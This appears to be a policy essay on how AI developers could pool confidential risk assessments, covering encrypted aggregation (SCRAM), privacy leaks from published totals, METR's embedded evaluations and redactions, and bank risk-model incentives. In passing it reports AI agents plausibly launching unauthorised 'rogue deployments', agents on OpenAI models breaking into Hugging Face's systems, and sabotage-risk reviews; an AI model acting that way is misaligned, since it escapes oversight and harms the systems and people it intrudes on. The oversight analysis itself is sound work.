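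Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020) reports that the pilot covered six companies, 171 security measures and 49 incidents. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports seven companies and 50 incidents, perhaps because the researchers recruited seven companies but one contributed no data.

de Castro (2020), in *Practical Homomorphic Encryption Implementations & Applications*, describes the procedure. The companies came from finance, health care, communications and retail, and had average revenues of $24 billion a year. They spent four months with the researchers agreeing on the questions and the format of the answers, and practised on dummy data. In April 2019 they ran two computations on real data.

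For the first, each company marked which of the 171 measures it had adopted, using a standard list from the Center for Internet Security, and the result was the adoption rate of each measure. For the second, each company listed its security incidents that had cost at least $5,000, with the loss from each and up to five measures that had failed or been missing. The platform divided each loss equally among the measures named for that incident, then added up the losses for each measure across all the companies.

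SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted data and get an encrypted answer. Each company generates a piece of a secret key and a matching public piece. The public pieces combine into one public key, which every company uses to encrypt its data. A central server then adds up the encrypted figures without being able to read them. The companies agree to unlock only the totals, and every company has to apply its piece of the secret key to do so. Nobody ever holds the whole key. A company can check the server's calculation by repeating it, because the same encrypted inputs always give the same encrypted output. However, a single company can prevent everyone from seeing the result by dropping out before the last step.

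Three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: failing to stop malware, communication over unauthorised ports (network connections that a company means to keep closed), and poor management of system activity logs. The losses from unauthorised ports were a surprise because every company had reported blocking them. Yes-or-no questions about a safeguard are evidently a poor measure of how well it works, and the same would be true for AI developers reporting on their own safeguards.

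The loss figures are rough because each loss was divided equally among the failures the company blamed for it. If a company blamed a $1 million loss on five failures, $200,000 was assigned to each, even if one had caused nearly all the damage. With only 49 incidents, a few large ones could also determine the ranking. Reynolds, one of the platform's developers, told MIT News that the team would need 70 or 80 companies to put a price on the failure of a particular defence.

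### What the published result gives away

The cryptography protects the inputs during the computation, but anyone who sees the result may be able to infer something about them. If B and D collude, they can subtract their own estimates, 20 and 5, from the total of 35 and learn that A's is 10. Using separate holders for the shares doesn't prevent this, because B and D need only the published total and their own estimates. Even without colluding, A can work out that B's and D's estimates add up to 25, so neither can have a risk above 2.5%.

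Further results make it easier to work out an individual estimate. Suppose C joins in the next quarter, the other estimates stay the same, and the total rises from 35 to 65. Everybody now knows that C's estimate is 3%.

Publishing two statistics about the same three developers can be just as revealing. Abbe and colleagues suggest computing a concentration index, the sum of the squares of each party's share of the total. For A, B and D the index is 0.43. A can multiply the exact index by the square of the total, 35², to get the sum of the squared estimates, 525, and then subtract its own squared estimate, 100. The squares of the other two estimates must add up to 425 and the estimates themselves to 25, so they must be 20 and 5. A learns both secret numbers, though not which rival has which. The paper's claim that nobody can reverse-engineer such measures is true of the messages the firms exchange,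 but not always of the results they publish. In lecture notes on reconstruction attacks, Wu makes the general point that releasing enough statistics, even imprecise ones, will eventually reveal the underlying data.

SCRAM has the same weakness. When the adoption rate for blocking unauthorised ports was 100%, anybody who knew which companies had taken part also knew each one's answer. This doesn't contradict the platform's security proof, because de Castro's definition of security explicitly excludes what the output may reveal. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* quotes the SCRAM team acknowledging that a small sample could leak the size of a single incident.

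A later use of the platform came close to doing so. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues collected data from 25 large American firms in one industry. Over two and a half years, three of the firms had reported four incidents, which cost $580,000 in all. The researchers could see only totals and the number of losses in each of five size bands, but by subtraction they estimated the largest loss at about $450,000. Their table of losses by cause also attributes exactly $75,000 to each of two failures involving backups. Since the platform splits each loss equally among its causes, both figures may well come from a single incident. An affected firm could narrow down the others' losses further by subtracting its own.

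The analysis also suffered because the published totals lacked detail. Reynolds and colleagues wanted to estimate how quickly losses grow as a firm's security gets weaker, but they had to fit their curve to three points, two of which they placed by judgement. Even so, the totals may have revealed more than the firms wanted.

Magrefty's 2024 thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, shows that the platform's published totals reveal sensitive information about individual companies. It does this by treating the totals as constraints on the unknown inputs and applying linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The thesis then tries to fix the problem by blurring the results without making them useless, which proves difficult in a small group.

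### Minimum sizes and dominance rules

Statistical offices face a similar problem when they publish totals for industries with few firms. They often require a minimum number of contributors, and chemical data trustees need a similar rule. With ten contributors, nine firms would have to collude to work out the tenth firm's figure.

If one contributor is much larger than the rest, the total is a good estimate of that contributor's figure, even when the group meets the minimum size. Offices therefore also use dominance rules. One kind withholds a total if the largest contributor accounts for more than a set share, such as half. B accounts for 57% of the total of 35, so this rule would withhold that total. Another kind withholds the total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest one's figure too closely. A can work out that B's figure is at most 25, which is within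 25% of the true figure.

These rules suit AI badly. Few companies develop the most advanced models, and a minimum of ten would rule out a total for the nine that the AI Safety Index grades. A dominance rule would withhold the industry's total risk whenever one developer was responsible for most of it, which a regulator would particularly want to know. Withholding the total would also reveal information, because developers who knew that the dominance rule had blocked it would know that one of them was far more dangerous than the others, and the safer ones could probably guess which.

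### Why random noise doesn't help

The best-known mathematical approach is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result before anyone sees it. The noise limits how much any one party's input can affect the probability of each possible published result. With a privacy parameter ε of 1, changing one developer's estimate can multiply or divide that probability by at most e (about 2.7). A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

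The usual noise follows a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell curve, with

scale = (largest change one party can make to the result) / ε.

If the developers cap their estimates at 5%, any one of them can change the total by up to 5 percentage points. With ε = 1, the scale of the noise is therefore 5 points, while the true total is only 3.5%. The error would be larger than the true total about half the time, and the published risk would be negative about a quarter of the time.

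Changing the settings doesn't solve the problem. A cap of 2% lowers the scale to 2 points, but the total would still be off by more than 2 points over a third of the time. It would also turn a developer's estimate of 4% into 2%, hiding the most dangerous company. With a cap of 5% and ε = 10, the scale is a tolerable half a point, but the guarantee allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000.

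Differential privacy works well for large groups because the noise doesn't grow with the number of participants. A thousand firms with the same average risk as A, B and D would have a total of 1,167 points, and noise with a scale of 5 points would hardly matter. SCRAM has had far fewer participants, and its users could tolerate little noise. Pence (2022) therefore looked for an alternative for its counts and, in the thesis *Beyond Cryptography*, proposed one called deniable privacy.

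Magrefty proposes two other methods. One adapts randomised response, a technique for asking people embarrassing questions. In its simplest form, each company privately flips a coin. If it gets heads, it answers truthfully; if it gets tails, it flips again and answers yes or no according to the result. No single answer then proves anything about the company that gave it, and the analyst can correct the count for the random answers. Magrefty's version first turns whole numbers into yes-or-no questions. The other method groups similar values into clusters and publishes only a summary of each. Both methods lose some accuracy. With the simple coin method, a count across six companies would typically be off by about two.

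A handful of AI developers would probably do better to publish a less detailed answer. If a regulator will act when the industry total exceeds 3%, the joint computation can output only "above" or "below". Comparing secret numbers takes more work than adding them, but it is still practical for so few parties. From the answer "above", A would still learn that B and D together exceed 2%. Repeating the comparison with limits of 3.2%, 3.4% and 3.6% would also narrow down the total quite closely. The developers should therefore agree on the limit in advance and run the comparison only once per reporting period.

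### Correct sums of incomparable numbers

A secure computation gives the right answer for whatever the parties enter, even if an input is wrong. If D forgets that the inputs are in tenths of a percentage point and enters 50 instead of 5, the total becomes 8%, and nobody can see why. Cryptographic proofs can show that an encrypted input lies within an agreed range without revealing it, but 50 might well fall within that range. Abbe and colleagues accept that their method can't guarantee truthful inputs, and would keep the inspections and penalties that regulators already use against false reports.

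Honest inputs can be just as misleading if the parties measured different things or put unequal effort into elicitation, and encryption makes such differences harder to find. The coordinators of the ammonia exercise found the mismatched pipe lengths because they could read the teams' work. Reynolds and colleagues never saw individual entries, so they could not clean their data in the usual way and relied on an automatic check before each upload. They list self-reported data and the lack of standard definitions in cybersecurity among their difficulties.

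*Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, a lecture by Weitzner (2024), one of SCRAM's developers, shows how large such differences can be. One slide compares SCRAM results from 84 participants, mostly collected for a study of American municipalities, with an insurance survey of 215. On a scale from 0 to 100, adoption of multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity at login) was 72 in the SCRAM data and 24 in the insurance survey. For staff training, the figures were 78 and 35. According to the slide, the two surveys used different methods and are not directly compatible. Averaging the two sets of answers under encryption would have produced a precise figure with no clear meaning.

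The parties therefore have to do most of the work before they encrypt anything. They need to agree openly on definitions, units and test settings, and could all practise on an invented case or a public model and compare their results. If the results differ widely, they can find out why without exposing a secret. SCRAM's four months of preparation probably improved the quality of its results more than the encryption did. Legal permissions take time too. America's DataHub, drawing on an American project that used secure multi-party computation, advises later projects to settle data rights and governance as a formal first step, and to allow a realistic amount of time for several organisations' reviews.

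A human intermediary with access to the evidence can judge whether an input is sound, which the cryptography can't do. The two could also work together if an assessor checked each developer's estimate and signed it digitally, and the joint computation accepted only signed inputs. No single assessor would then need to see every developer's figures.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

Adding up estimates under encryption takes little computation, but running a large AI model that way is still very slow. Secure hardware is faster. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Through remote attestation, the chip also signs a statement identifying the program it is running, so outsiders can check the program before they send it any data.

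This could help with tests where each side wants to keep its input secret from the other. Both sides would first inspect the program that runs the test. The developer would then load its model, the evaluator would load its secret questions on biological weapons, and the program would output only the score. The evaluator couldn't copy the model, and the developer couldn't train later models on the questions. The chip could also report a digital fingerprint of the model file, which the evaluator could compare with that of the version customers use. This would stop a developer from submitting a weaker model for the test.

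IDC (2025), a market research firm, surveyed 600 IT leaders and found that 75% of their organisations were using the technology, mostly in pilots, and only 18% had it in production. The survey covers business computing in general, so it is weak evidence that the hardware is ready for tests of the largest AI models, which run across many chips at once.

Secure hardware also requires more trust than secret sharing does. The parties must trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips by measuring signals such as timing and power use. A developer whose model is worth billions, or an evaluator whose questions concern weapons, may not accept that risk.

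Releasing only a score also makes faults in the test harder to find. The institutes that tested Llama-3.1 found out why Singapore's score was too low only by reading one another's transcripts. A sealed test with the same faults would have produced the same wrong score, with a valid certificate that the program had run as agreed. The evaluator should therefore first debug the program on harmless questions and a public model. The parties could also let an approved person read a sample of the real transcripts inside the sealed system, provided that only the score leaves it.

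## Outside assessors who see confidential evidence

Companies can let one body read everyone's confidential evidence instead of encrypting their figures. That body would judge all the evidence by one method and publish a joint result. This would require companies to trust it with their secrets and readers to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR tried this in early 2026, when it began an industry assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered the risk that companies might lose control of their AI systems, the subject METR had proposed the year before.

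Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information, such as how their staff used agents, and reported some incidents in confidence. METR tested the agents' abilities on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It judged whether agents might attempt something harmful mainly from real incidents and the incentives that training creates, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations.

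METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's collection of posts about the project, the companies could decide which pieces of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over the report.

The public result covered the four companies together. Their agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

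METR's claim that no rogue deployment could have survived has to be true at all four companies, so whether METR can make it depends on the company with the weakest defences, not on an average or a total. This is like taking the largest figure in the earlier example, except that it needs only a common question, not a common numerical scale. The statement doesn't identify the company that came closest to the limit or give the chance of an attempt in any one year. A regulator could use it to decide whether the industry needs emergency action, but not to choose which company to inspect first.

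This anonymity and the right to withdraw silently probably made it easier for four rivals to take part. But if a company can still leave after seeing its own results, the joint statement will tend to cover the companies with less to hide. Setting the withdrawal deadline before any testing starts would prevent this. METR could also publish the number of withdrawals without naming the companies, though in such a small industry people would probably guess who had left.

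### Checking an assessment before pooling it

METR also reviews risk assessments that Anthropic writes about itself. METR's *Updates* list five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. For the earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft both with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be hidden from readers. For *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR again read the unredacted text and found that it presented most of the evidence clearly.

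METR (2026) was much more critical in May. Anthropic's February report had said there was a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If nine of ten employees say no and one leaves the question blank, reporting ten noes makes the staff look unanimous. This is the same mistake as changing "not assessed" to "low". METR also thought the argument overlooked that a model could substantially speed up AI research well before it could automate it.

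METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since the model's release, METR had run its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the rating.

Anthropic's "very low" rating was right, but its support for the rating was inadequate. A body that pooled only ratings would have accepted this one without discovering how weak the support was, while a body that pooled evidence would have copied the miscounted survey into its own analysis. Checking the assessment first would have been worthwhile in either case, even though it didn't change the rating.

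METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the next report, from August. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Two developers could therefore both report "low" even though only one had crossed its threshold. A shared risk profile should record the risk rating separately from whether the threshold has been crossed, and include any disagreement between the developer and its reviewer.

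An outside review can also cover only part of the evidence. The February report relied substantially on internal evaluations, monitoring and the staff survey. METR had seen only some of this material, partly through other projects with Anthropic, and did not review whether the company was right to leave it out of the report. A pooled assessment that describes a report as reviewed should therefore list what the reviewer saw.

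### An estimate with most of its evidence removed

METR's most detailed work inside a single company is its study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text.

As thezvi describes, Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not on the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject very well spent a lot of time collecting data, doing analysis and commenting on METR's work. Their help probably made the study more accurate, but it also made METR depend more on Anthropic's view of its own data.

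METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. At 1.3 times, one year would bring almost 16 months of progress at the old rate, and at 3 times it would bring three years of progress.

This range is METR's judgement rather than a calculated confidence interval. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a calculated 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's wider range makes sense because the index might not track progress accurately. For example, it focuses on easily verified tasks, and Anthropic's early rate of progress may have been unusually slow.

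METR's judgement also strongly affected how it used the staff's own reports. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. This doesn't contradict a doubling of the company's rate of progress, because that isn't the same as a person's output on their own tasks. But a body that collected only staff surveys might have reported a much larger speed-up.

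METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions limited how it could present more detailed estimates. Members of METR's team also disagreed about some findings.

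Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could speed up other developers. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought they were the right choice.

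The safety argument is plausible, because a precise account of which research methods work best would help any competitor. But there are both commercial and safety reasons to remove the same passages, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. Because the public can't see this material, it has to rely on METR's judgement much more than METR considers ideal.

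The redactions also make the result harder to pool. Suppose another assessor estimated the speed-up at a rival company, using what Anthropic and the rival had each learned about future bottlenecks. Someone combining the two estimates would need to know whether they relied on the same evidence, just as with the two institutes that both reported 10%. If both companies redact that evidence, only someone with access to the unredacted reports can find out.

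### Saying that something is missing

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report, but METR had the right to disclose whether the company had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

This rule lets readers distinguish between reports that would otherwise both be marked only "redacted". When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, its published report left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato listed these omissions online and said none had affected the conclusions. In the Anthropic report, METR said the removed evidence had mattered a great deal. Readers can reasonably treat the GPT-5 report as nearly complete and the Anthropic report as a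 summary of a case made elsewhere.

Even with this rule, readers have to trust the assessor to judge whether a redaction mattered. Describing the missing evidence can also reveal it, and METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe for that reason. The rule also lets the assessor speak without requiring it to. An assessor that wanted to stay on good terms with a company might say nothing, and readers could mistake its silence for good news. A pooling protocol should therefore require a statement for every assessment, even when the company has removed nothing.

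### Publication rights at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's November study was separate from Anthropic's newer programme, in which outside evaluators work inside the company for longer periods. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gives these evaluators deep access because it can't publish everything relevant to safety itself, and that they will share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

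CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have the highest of three tiers of access. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out many of the terms. The table compares the publication rights in six of these arrangements.

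| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the assessor can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Selected models, training records and staff for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
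| OpenAI, Transluce | Selected models and alignment tests for six weeks | No public results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo also can't publish something important that an OpenAI employee tells one of its researchers in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule should keep rumours out of the reports, but it also means that Apollo relies on OpenAI to confirm unfavourable information that Apollo can't establish independently.

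OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

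Using the same assessor for every company makes the results easier to compare only if the companies also grant it the same access. METR can assess Anthropic's risks and practices broadly, but its agreed assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says this is less than METR proposed, although the two have provisionally agreed on another assessment. If METR found more problems at Anthropic, the reason might be that it could examine more there.

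Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a common way to describe that access. They note that evaluators often have little time and limited access to models and information, which can reduce confidence in the results, and that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. If each result came with a standard description, readers could at least see when two assessors had worked under different conditions.

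Anthropic now promises that at its highest tier it will require only narrowly defined redactions, whereas in the November study it could remove anything non-public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the permitted categories as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If that list is complete, Anthropic would have had trouble justifying many of the November redactions under the new terms. METR's first assessment under those terms will be a much better test of Anthropic's openness than the announcement was.

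### Keeping companies' secrets apart

An assessor that works with several rivals has to keep each one's secrets from reaching the others, including through its own staff. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. Each non-public model gets a codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it means. Only researchers who are evaluating a model can run it or read its output. They also work on a separate copy of METR's analysis code.

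Many of METR's precautions are about what staff say. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that calendar entries can appear on meeting-room screens, and that betting on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. Staff also shouldn't confirm that METR has no access to a particular model, because if it denied having access to three of four companies' new models and declined to comment on the fourth, everybody would know it was testing that one.

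METR also tells staff to avoid blanket statements such as "no lab can do this yet", except in official communication. Such a statement discloses something about every company at once. The pilot's joint result was much like this, since it described what agents at four companies could not do. The companies and the assessor need to agree beforehand on how much the published result may reveal, as with a total computed under encryption.

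Keeping several companies' secrets in one place is dangerous even with careful staff. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, a badly secured program that a researcher had put on the internet let an attacker steal a key to METR's account for public models. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations regularly use enormous amounts of computing, and because the credits were free.

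In May, attackers used AI agents to search METR's systems for weaknesses, possibly to gain access to unreleased models. At about the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a flaw that could have exposed unpublished data. The database behind it was meant to hold results only from non-sensitive models, but somebody had accidentally included some sensitive model output. An outside researcher reported the flaw. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered it or read any sensitive information.

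METR called both incidents near misses. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. The May incident is a warning for designers of trusted intermediaries, because sensitive data ended up in the wrong database even though METR already had rules for separating it. Attackers also have more reason to target an organisation with access to several developers' models than one with access to a single developer's.

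Assessors can reduce this danger by reading the evidence on the company's computers and taking away only their conclusions, so that no central archive exists for anyone to steal. Companies still worry about what the assessors remember. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Two measures under discussion are to have employees watch the evaluators work and to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

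Banning assessors from working at two companies at once would protect secrets but make pooling harder, because different people would assess each company. Some of the differences between the results would then come from the assessors, as they did with the ammonia store. One possible compromise is for separate teams to collect evidence at each company while a small group with stronger security restrictions compares their conclusions.

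### Stating how much an assessment can be trusted

When a profile combines several assessments, readers need to know how closely each one was checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely mostly on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its internal models, security and decision-making.

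AAL-1 described the best practice in AI in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a starting point for all advanced developers. They consider AAL-2 a near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at company-wide risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

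In the earlier example, suppose auditors have checked A's estimate of 1% and B's of 2% at AAL-2, but D's 0.5% is the company's own unchecked figure. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one event is 3.5%. If D's true risk is ten times what it reported, the chance is 7.8%. Labelling the total "AAL-2" because most of the inputs have that level would hide the fact that D's figure is unchecked. An analyst can use the levels to decide which figure to check next, but not to work out how much to adjust D's figure.

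The assurance levels describe how confident the auditor can be, which may differ greatly from how much the public can verify. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic but had to leave most of its best evidence out of its published report. A shared risk profile therefore needs to show the assurance level next to the statement about redactions.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, with the finding lapsing automatically once those conditions no longer apply. This would be useful for METR's pilot result, because METR expected agents to become more capable of sustaining rogue deployments within months. Some of the proposal's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted it. That is no reason to reject the levels, but somebody other than the auditors should decide whether an audit meets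 its claimed level. Brundage and colleagues recommend a separate body to oversee the auditors.

### Depending on the goodwill of the companies

Assessors depend on companies for access, and critics argue that this makes them reluctant to offend those companies. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can limit what assessors see, choose which staff they speak to and set different terms for each organisation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up in exchange for their privileged access.

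METR depends on AI developers more for access than for money. It takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, so it could presumably survive a dispute with one developer, but it could not easily replace the access it would lose.

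An investigation at OpenAI shows how this dependence can affect the work. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. According to The Indian Express, the work was planned for two days but took six, over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

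OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They admitted that their decisions about writing and redacting it were influenced by a concern not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This admission is direct evidence for the critics' argument.

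However, METR has published several findings unfavourable to Anthropic. It called the evidence in one risk report inadequate, and it thought the models in the next might already have crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic continued to work with METR and then gave it more access, so criticism doesn't always end the relationship. But Anthropic chose to invite this scrutiny. A developer that expects much worse results has less reason to do so, and nobody knows what METR would have found there.

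An unfavourable finding from an invited assessor is stronger evidence than a favourable one, because invited assessors are under pressure to be lenient. The need for an invitation may affect which companies are assessed more than it affects what assessors write about them. Guaranteeing assessors editorial independence does not solve the problem of companies that never invite them.

Standard terms would help by leaving less to private negotiation. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, according to people familiar with the talks, and within three days Anthropic's negotiations with some evaluators had changed. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions with evaluators, while OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter demanding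 independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR has asked for private interviews with staff and timely publication. Brundage and colleagues would add disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between companies and auditors, and terms that stop a company from choosing an auditor for its leniency.

They would also have auditors give unredacted reports to companies' boards and, in some cases, to regulators. For a study like METR's in November, this could keep the details from competitors while letting someone outside METR and Anthropic check whether the evidence supports a doubling. The company would still have to agree to the study. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise of independent evaluation. But the one-page accord doesn't explain how the evaluations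 should work, and President Trump has described it as "morally binding".

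## Incentives to report honestly and the laws on sharing

An assessor who depends on a company's invitation may judge it too leniently, but a company that assesses itself has a more direct reason to report a low risk. The best evidence of how much this incentive distorts the figures comes from banking. Several banks often lend to the same borrower, and each must tell its regulator how risky that borrower is.

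### Banks that rate their own loans

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Early international rules gave all ordinary company loans the same weight. Basel II, a 2004 revision, let large banks calculate the weights from their own estimates, mainly of how likely a borrower is to default and how much of the loan the bank would then lose.

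Plosser and Santos (2014) calculate in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that a loan with typical terms has a risk weight of about 90% if its chance of default is 1.5%, and about 75% if it is 0.8%. A bank with $9 million of capital and $100 million of such loans would have a capital ratio of 10% (9/90) with the higher estimate and 12% (9/75) with the lower one. The lower estimate makes the bank look safer, although its capital and loans are the same.

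The Basel Committee, the group of bank supervisors that writes these rules, wanted to know how much the estimates depend on which bank makes them. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes an exercise in which 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions rated borrowers from one list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. The loans were mostly hypothetical, but each bank rated only borrowers to which it had some real exposure, so the committee could be fairly confident that the banks were reporting estimates they actually used.

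The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For many of the governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of the share they would lose in a default covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. Required capital rises in proportion to this share, so a bank that expects to lose 50% needs two and a half times as much capital as one that expects to lose 20%. The committee then calculated how much a bank's 10% capital ratio would change if it used the median estimates instead of its own. For 22 of the 32 banks, the change would be less than one percentage point. For the most extreme, the ratio would rise or fall by up to two points, so two banks that both report 10% could have ratios of 8% and 12% under common estimates.

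Much of this disagreement may have been innocent. The committee visited 12 of the banks and found that some outliers had applied data on medium-sized firms to very large ones. Others had seen so few defaults that they used judgement to adjust their figures. The committee also warned that an outlier isn't necessarily wrong, because nobody knows the true risk.

Plosser and Santos, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked for a motive behind the differences in banks' risk estimates. They studied 15 banks and 14,870 large loans, each shared among several lenders, from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, they compared each bank's estimate of the chance of default with the median of the reported estimates. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

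Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates of a borrower's chance of default. If a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate was about 0.07 percentage points lower on average, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in estimates between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point.

Plosser and Santos tested whether banks with thin capital were simply more optimistic, or lent only where they saw less risk than others did. Neither explanation removed the effect. The link also appeared when they followed the same bank over time. It was stronger for large loans, which affect the capital ratio more, and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The risk estimates of thinly capitalised banks were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests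 that the banks set prices using information they had left out of their estimates.

Together these results are good evidence of a motive, but they don't show how wrong the estimates were. An average of only 2.4 reporting banks shared each loan, and if two banks estimate 1% and 2%, their median can't show which is wrong. Plosser and Santos cite a German study by Behn and colleagues that looked at defaults. It found that banks reported lower chances of default on loans where their own estimates set the capital requirement than on loans where a standard rule did, yet the first group of loans defaulted more often.

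### Benchmarks and floors

One remedy is for supervisors to publish typical estimates for each kind of loan and question any bank whose estimates differ from them. The Basel Committee proposed such benchmarks, but warned that banks might treat them as a safe harbour and that higher estimates might fall towards the lower ones.

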